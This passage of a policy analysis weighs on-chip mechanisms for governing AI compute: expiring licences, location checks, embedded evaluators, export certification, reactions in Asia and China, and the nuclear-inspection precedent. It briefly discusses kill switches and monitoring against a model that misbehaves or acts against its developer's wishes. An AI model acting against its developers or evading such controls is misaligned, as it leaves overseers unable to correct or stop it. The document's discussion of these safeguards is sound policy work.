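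Longer licences would reduce this risk. If each licence lasted six months and the issuer renewed it every three months, the issuer could be out of action for almost three months before any chip stopped. But this would also weaken the government's control, because the chips would keep running for about three months after a refused renewal.

Recording the computation of a large US cluster could expose trade secrets. A counter that reported the total operations in a training run, for example, would help a rival estimate the model's cost and size. In its June 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) gives both, along with a model's architecture, as examples of proprietary details that outside evaluators should keep secret. A location check would reveal little about such a cluster, because satellite images and planning records often show where it is.

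Shavit's hashes and FlexHEG's signed statements are partial answers. They protect information that the inspector doesn't need, but they protect less when the inspector has to see more, for instance to check whether the training data included code for cyberattacks.

Operating licences that expire would also give the government more power over developers, because the chips would stop working unless the issuer renewed the licence. Under ordinary regulation, a developer can usually keep training until an agency orders it to stop, and it can challenge the order in court. With expiring licences, a slow or hostile agency could halt a company without formally accusing it of anything, and the company would lose money every day while it appealed.

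Some of the limits on agency power in Anthropic's framework could carry over to chip licences. An agency might have to go to court before imposing a penalty, act only on a fixed list of violations and treat equally capable models alike. Under the first rule, licences would renew automatically unless a judge ordered otherwise. That would remove much of the danger of arbitrary refusal but make the licence slower to use in an emergency. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic proposes a temporary order that lapses after a set time unless a court upholds it.

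### What the frontier developers have said

Anthropic has taken the clearest position. It supports the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, and it left ITI in September 2026 after the association asked Congress to remove all three from the defence bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In 2025 it asked for stricter export controls but did not propose building any feature into the chips. It wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. It also asked the government to consider lowering the number of H100s that buyers in many countries could order without a licence, which was then 1,700.

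Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting chip sales to foreign buyers. In its 2025 comment, the company said that a chip shortage was constraining American labs, and that the world could not soon build enough AI infrastructure for both the United States and other countries. Restrictions would leave more chips for companies like Anthropic and slow its Chinese competitors.

OpenAI's views are less clear. It belongs to ITI, whose spokesperson told Axios that its members were "aligned" against the three bills. But Anthropic's departure shows that at least one member was not, so membership is weak evidence of what any particular company thinks.

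Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, called for much stronger features in the company's own hardware. Ho told a conference in September 2025 that AI clusters should have real-time kill switches and constant monitoring for abnormal behaviour. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, safety software is built on the assumption that people can turn off the hardware, and Ho wanted to make sure they could. Ho was describing protection against a misbehaving model and did not propose giving the government control of the kill switches.

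Google also belongs to ITI. The other main evidence of its attitude to location checks is the Reuters report that it tracks its own chips. This shows that Google finds tracking useful, but not whether it would accept a regulator's requirements. *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in July 2025 against new export controls that could stop US companies from becoming the leading exporters of AI services. The reported remarks concern export policy in general, so they don't show whether Microsoft would object to a location check that came with easier access to foreign markets.

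Anthropic comes closest to supporting limits on others that it has not accepted for itself. It backs compulsory mechanisms in exported chips, but the duties it proposes for frontier developers do not include a mechanism in their US clusters. The export rule would still cover any chips Anthropic used abroad.

The charge of double standards is much weaker for regulation as a whole. Anthropic's framework would cover companies, including Anthropic itself, that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for catastrophic risks and let outside evaluators see unredacted reports. The framework also sets out several ways for the government to punish or block the release of an unsafe model. These measures would limit a developer far more than a location check on chips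 in Malaysia.

### Ball's case for regulating the company

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan, has argued against basing domestic AI rules on computation. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that rules for frontier AI apply to certain companies, identified by features such as their spending on AI research, instead of to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

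On this view, computation is an unreliable guide to danger because new techniques can make a model more capable without a much larger initial training run. A rule about one training run would also miss some of the most important risks, which arise from a company's conduct as a whole, such as using a powerful model internally before releasing it or failing to protect its research from spies.

The argument counts against a chip licence that depends only on the size of a run, because a reckless developer could stay below the limit and a careful one could exceed it. Regulating the company also avoids giving an official the power to switch off chips.

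Defenders of chip mechanisms can reply that choosing which companies to regulate is separate from checking what they do. A regulator could select companies by their spending and still want evidence of their computation that did not come from them. Anthropic's framework combines a training threshold with revenue or spending, and leaves room for a test based on capabilities later. A rule aimed at known companies would also miss an unknown one that quietly assembled a large cluster, but chip records might reveal it.

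This reply is a good argument for reporting and records, but a weaker one for operating licences in the clusters of companies that the government already knows and can visit and sue.

### Oversight without chip features

Governments and outside experts can examine developers more directly. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal law would require companies to have a frontier model evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

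OpenAI's plan also calls for annual audits, but these would test whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Khan notes that the company would write that framework and decide which trade secrets to leave out of its public reports. Khan proposes that companies file the full reports confidentially with a regulator, who could check the omissions.

Embedded evaluators see more of a developer's work. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and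 ask for delays.

These evaluators can investigate things that no chip can detect, such as whether a safety test was any good or whether managers ignored its result. They also avoid most of the objections to a domestic hardware mandate, because they add no code to the chips, cannot cause an outage and have no power to stop a company. Trade secrets are still a problem, because the evaluators see much confidential material and the companies keep some control over what the evaluators publish.

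The arrangements depend on agreements with developers, which bind a company less than a law would. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can publish a warning, but someone else has to act on it. Congress could require access and give a regulator the power to respond, as some of the options in Anthropic's framework would. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

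The case for chip mechanisms is weaker in the United States than abroad because so few companies would need oversight. Exported chips end up in many data centres under foreign law, where US officials have few inspectors and limited powers. In the United States, a few teams of inspectors could cover all the leading developers, and a court could order a company to shut down a cluster even if its chips had no built-in mechanism.

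Hardware would still help if a developer lied about a cluster or hid a training run from its evaluators, because chip records could show that the computation had taken place. An evaluator could then ask what it was for. A built-in switch is easier to justify when there is no time to get a court order, such as when a model is acting against its developer's wishes. Ho was worried about that case, in which the developer itself would want to hold the switch.

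## Whether other countries would accept controls the US does not apply to itself

The US government could learn a good deal about its own developers from inspectors, courts and embedded evaluators, but a foreign government would learn very little from them because it cannot send its own staff into a US data centre. How much this matters depends on what the United States wants from the other country.

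In a sale, the US offers chips in return for the buyer accepting a mechanism. A data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur that agrees to daily location checks needs to know what the checks reveal, what they cost and whether the chips are worth the trouble, but it can decide without knowing what US developers such as OpenAI are training. The terms can therefore be one-sided and hold for as long as the buyer has no good substitute for the chips.

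In an agreement to limit dangerous AI development, the US would offer to hold back in exchange for another country doing the same. Suppose the US and China both promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each would fall behind if the other cheated, so each would want evidence about the other's clusters. China couldn't use reports on Nvidia chips in Malaysia to check what clusters in Texas were training, so the US would have to open its own clusters to checks on training, such as the inspections in Shavit's scheme.

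Export-only mechanisms can therefore support a sale, but they don't collect all the evidence an agreement needs. They could still help the US and China find hidden clusters in third countries, which would worry both governments, because records of exported chips would show where to look. The US could also offer countries that joined easier access to chips. But China would have little reason to trust records that only the Commerce Department could see.

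### Larger orders for certified chips

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, written by Burga for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives a detailed plan for such a sale. The plan would have amended a January 2025 export rule that let a company in most countries buy up to 1,700 H100s a year, or equivalent chips, without a licence. That many H100s would have cost about $42.5 million.

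Burga would cut the limit to 200 chips for buyers in countries where smuggling is a particular worry, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. A buyer could still have 1,700 if BIS had certified the chip model as highly secure. The chip would need a feature that let the exporter and BIS check regularly, perhaps monthly, that it had not moved to a forbidden destination, or one that sharply reduced its usefulness for purposes such as training models with military uses, or both. Tampering would also have to be expensive or easy to detect.

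At peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need about 68 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 200 would need about 19 months. Smuggling would also take more work under the lower limit. Someone trying to collect 10,000 chips in a year would need six front companies under the old limit of 1,700 and 50 under the new limit of 200. Burga notes that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so 50 of them would add almost nothing to the $250 million price of the chips. The deterrent would be the difficulty of placing 50 false orders without anyone noticing.

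The plan relies on chipmakers wanting to sell more. In 2016, BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard, and according to Burga, all the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. But customers had their own reasons to want encryption, because it protects their data. A location check mainly protects US government interests, and the buyer's reward is permission to buy more chips.

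Some buyers would not see this as a reward. A company in Singapore that could already order 1,700 ordinary chips would have to accept monitored ones to keep the same allowance. Burga openly presents the plan as a way to tighten controls on less secure chips. The plan would not offer certified chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the mechanism.

The Trump administration abandoned the January 2025 rule that May, so the plan's figures are out of date. But the interim rule on remote access that BIS issued in November 2026 also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, as 蔺 (2026) reports in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*. BIS could offer those companies the same kind of deal, with faster licences for certified chips.

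### What buyers have accepted so far

The Gulf states have accepted much heavier terms than a location check. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates agreed to US security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over ten years. In November 2025 the US approved exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies, one in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. The US accepted no comparable conditions on its own data centres.

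Governments in Southeast Asia responded mildly to the November 2026 rule. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to become a hub for sending US goods on to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects.

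Some of these governments were already helping to look for missing chips. Malaysia was checking with customs officials whether chips had left the country. After a request from the FBI, Indonesian officials raided the local office of Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, and found server racks with no GPUs. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

None of the four governments is reported to have asked the US to accept the same checks at home. But they had only about a day to consider the rule. They were also responding to a licensing rule, and might object more strongly to a device in their data centres that reports to a foreign server.

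One part of the rule may apply to US companies too. Ang describes it as requiring large data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence before offering computing power to companies based in China. On its face, that includes data centres in the United States, so American and Malaysian cloud companies would have the same duty.

European objections have so far been mostly about unequal treatment among buyers. The January 2025 rule exempted 18 countries and territories from its limits, including Germany and nine other members of the European Union, but not the other 17 members, such as Poland. The European Commission said it was concerned about the restrictions on those 17 countries and argued that the EU should be able to buy US chips without limits. It did not object that American companies had no limit. A plan like Burga's would face the same complaint about unequal treatment if it restricted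 some allies and not others.

Fudan University makes a broader objection in its analysis of a draft US rule, which the administration withdrew in March 2026. According to press leaks, the draft would have imposed tougher conditions on larger purchases. Buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have had to disclose their data centre's purpose, its customers and the architecture of their models. For purchases of more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer to invest in US AI.

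The analysis calls this "one-way transparency" and warns that data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia could become, in effect, American enclaves. It comes from a university in Shanghai, and Chinese readers might welcome its conclusion that buying American chips is a bad bargain. But US trade associations also expect foreign governments to react in much the same way. The Emirates' decision shows only that a government may decide the chips are worth it.

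Few countries have much choice about accepting such controls. According to a count cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the big cloud companies offered GPUs in 49 regions in the United States and China combined, and in 52 regions across 28 other countries. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects restrictions without a supervised alternative to push users towards smuggled chips, foreign clouds and models they can download and run unsupervised. On that view, buyers who accept monitoring only because they have no alternative will leave when they find one, and the US will then know less about what they are doing.

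### China's reaction

China objected to chip tracking before the US had required it of anyone. On 31 July 2025 the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, about two weeks after the Trump administration let the company resume sales of the chip. The regulator's statement referred to US lawmakers' demands for tracking (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator also said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

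Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published a longer denial in English and Chinese the following week. The same day, according to the Taipei Times, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to make chips easier to track. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, Bloomberg Government reported in *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

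The episode supports the industry's warning that suspicion can reduce sales regardless of what a check finds. The Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction, and the regulator published no evidence of a hidden feature in the H20. But it doesn't show that tracking was the main reason for China's reluctance to buy, because China has since held back other US chips for different reasons.

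The H200 is the clearest example. By August 2026 China was admitting a limited number of these chips case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on US technology, even though Chinese companies wanted the chips.

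An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those 600,000 chips have more than seven times the estimated computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger. A government that leaves so much computing power in storage is unlikely to change its mind because Congress drops a location check. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that China was also drafting a roughly $295 billion five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres using 80 per cent Chinese technology.

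Beijing's official statements in 2026 are mainly about trade. In July, after reports that the Senate would add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defence package, an embassy spokesman accused the US of "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". The statement, quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), does not mention location checks. In November the foreign ministry called the remote-access rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of US law outside US borders.

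Neither statement contains a complaint that American clusters are exempt. If China's grievance is that the US is holding back Chinese industry, timing the chips in Texas as well would not remove it. Equal treatment would matter to Beijing mainly in an agreement that also limited US developers.

Chinese companies have been keener on US chips than their government has. They rented Nvidia chips abroad until the November rule threatened that supply. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent was considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget, which had been planned at 30 billion yuan (roughly $4 billion) or more, to domestic suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were also shifting money to domestic chips. All three were waiting to see how strictly the US would enforce the rule, and Chinese factories could not meet the demand.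 The companies seem willing to accept a good deal of monitoring, but their government may not let them.

The move to Chinese chips also limits what export mechanisms could contribute to an agreement. The US cannot use its laws to put a location check in a chip that Huawei designs, a Chinese factory makes and Alibaba installs near Beijing. If the planned network applied its 80 per cent target to chips, US mechanisms could cover at most a fifth of its chips. Inspectors could reach the rest only with China's consent, and China would probably want access to American clusters in return.

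### The nuclear precedent

Most of the world has accepted unequal inspections before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their civilian nuclear material. The treaty did not require inspections in the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

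During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries with growing nuclear industries, including West Germany and Japan, complained that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage to American ones, which would not be inspected. They said inspections would cost money and interrupt work, and inspectors might carry trade secrets to competitors. President Johnson answered in December 1967 that the US was not asking any country to accept safeguards it would refuse itself. He offered to open US nuclear plants to IAEA inspection, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer within days.

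The resulting agreement between the US and the IAEA took effect in 1980. The US gives the agency a list of eligible plants, at times more than 200, and the agency chooses which to inspect. It has inspected only a few. It has little reason to spend money checking whether a country that may lawfully own nuclear weapons is diverting civilian uranium to make them. The US can also take a plant off the list.

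The offer worked fairly well as diplomacy. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before the US agreement was even in force. The other four nuclear powers later made voluntary offers too, including China in 1988. But the US offer was only one of several inducements. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons also gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament, and some had the protection of an American alliance. India thought the treaty discriminatory, never joined it, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

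The US could fairly easily make an offer like Johnson's for chips by inviting an outside body to run the same location checks on commercial clusters in Oregon or Virginia that BIS required in Singapore. A neocloud in Singapore could then no longer complain that its American competitors avoided the checks. Some US companies might not mind, since Lambda has already tried Fleet Intelligence voluntarily.

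An offer like Johnson's would help with a sale, but it would be a poor model for an agreement with China. Johnson could open civilian plants and keep the weapons plants closed because they were mostly in separate places. Companies train frontier models in commercial data centres, often on the same kinds of chip they use to serve customers. If the US excluded every site that mattered to national security, it would probably exclude the clusters China most wanted to see, and including those clusters would mean offering far more than Johnson did.

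China's position also differs from that of most countries that accepted nuclear inspections, which had no nuclear weapons and agreed not to acquire them. China already has a large AI industry and is unlikely to sign a treaty that treats it like a country without one. The mechanisms in the Chip Security Act also come with no American promise comparable to the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, which they have been slow to keep.

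Uranium is easier to inspect than computation. Inspectors can weigh it, and enriching it to weapons grade takes specialised equipment, but counting every chip in a cluster doesn't tell an inspector what the chips have computed. The agreements between Washington and Moscow to limit their own missiles are closer to what an AI agreement would need, because each side let the other's inspectors into its bases.

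Gomes argues that governing AI will probably require an international institution similar to the IAEA, supported by attestation in chips. The IAEA was already more than ten years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and the US offer to accept its inspections still took 13 years to become a working agreement. An AI body would have to start from nothing while the technology it inspected changed every few months.

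### Who would make a chip that both sides trust

Mechanisms for exported chips protect against a dishonest owner. Their designers assume that the manufacturer is honest, because the US government trusts Nvidia more than it trusts a reseller in Malaysia. Under a US-China agreement, China would have to worry about the manufacturer too. Nvidia certifies the keys in its chips and signs their firmware. If the US government secretly ordered it to sign firmware that under-reported training, a Chinese inspector would still see valid signatures. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

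A cluster's owner, by contrast, would fear that a verification device might leak secrets or contain an off switch. China's regulator already suspected this of the H20. The table shows where each kind of mistrust could arise and what might reduce it.

| Stage | What a suspicious government would fear | What might help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A hidden function in the plans | Open plans that both governments' engineers review | A complex chip is hard to review completely |
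| Manufacture | Chips that differ from the plans | Taking apart chips chosen at random | Some changes are very hard to see |
| Keys | Valid signatures from a device that lies | Both governments supervise the loading of keys | Someone copies a key later |
| Firmware | An update that misreports training | Updates need both governments' signatures | Either government can block an urgent repair |
| Inspection | Spying, or inspectors who look away | Mixed teams, and a right to refuse individuals | Refusals and delays |

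Verifying nuclear warheads poses a similar problem. The inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged the measuring instrument, and the host must be sure that the instrument won't reveal the warhead's design. One remedy is to make several identical instruments and let the inspector randomly choose which to use and which to take home and dismantle.

The method could work for chips. If 5 per cent of the chips in a cluster had a circuit for hiding training, dismantling 59 at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. At $40,000 each, the dismantled chips would cost about $2.4 million, a small fraction of the $4 billion price of a 100,000-chip cluster. If only 0.1 per cent of the chips in that cluster had the circuit, the same sample would probably miss them, but those 100 chips would be too few to hide a frontier training run.

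The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise any altered chip they examine. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that someone could sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without altering any wiring visible under an optical microscope. Other researchers later detected such changes with electron microscopes, but inspectors would have 80 billion transistors to examine on an H100.

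The guarantee processor is attractive partly because a small verification chip next to the AI chip would be easier to check. Manufacturers might be able to make it with an older process that plants in both China and US-allied countries can run. Neither the US nor China would then have to depend on the most advanced factories in Taiwan, which the two countries might one day fight over. But a guarantee processor made this way might be too slow for the AI chip's traffic, so designers may have to choose between a device that both governments can check and one that is fast enough for a frontier cluster.

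Control of the keys raises the same question of membership. Foster's plan to divide a signing key among six countries in the chip supply chain might reassure Japan or the Netherlands, if they were among the six. It would reassure China much less unless China held a share, and members of Congress who voted for the Chip Security Act to keep chips from the Chinese government would find it hard to support giving China one.

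Two rival governments would probably need longer to design a chip together than the five and a half to eight years that Ansari's figures imply for offline licensing. An early agreement would therefore have to depend mainly on people, cameras, seals and sales records, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes.
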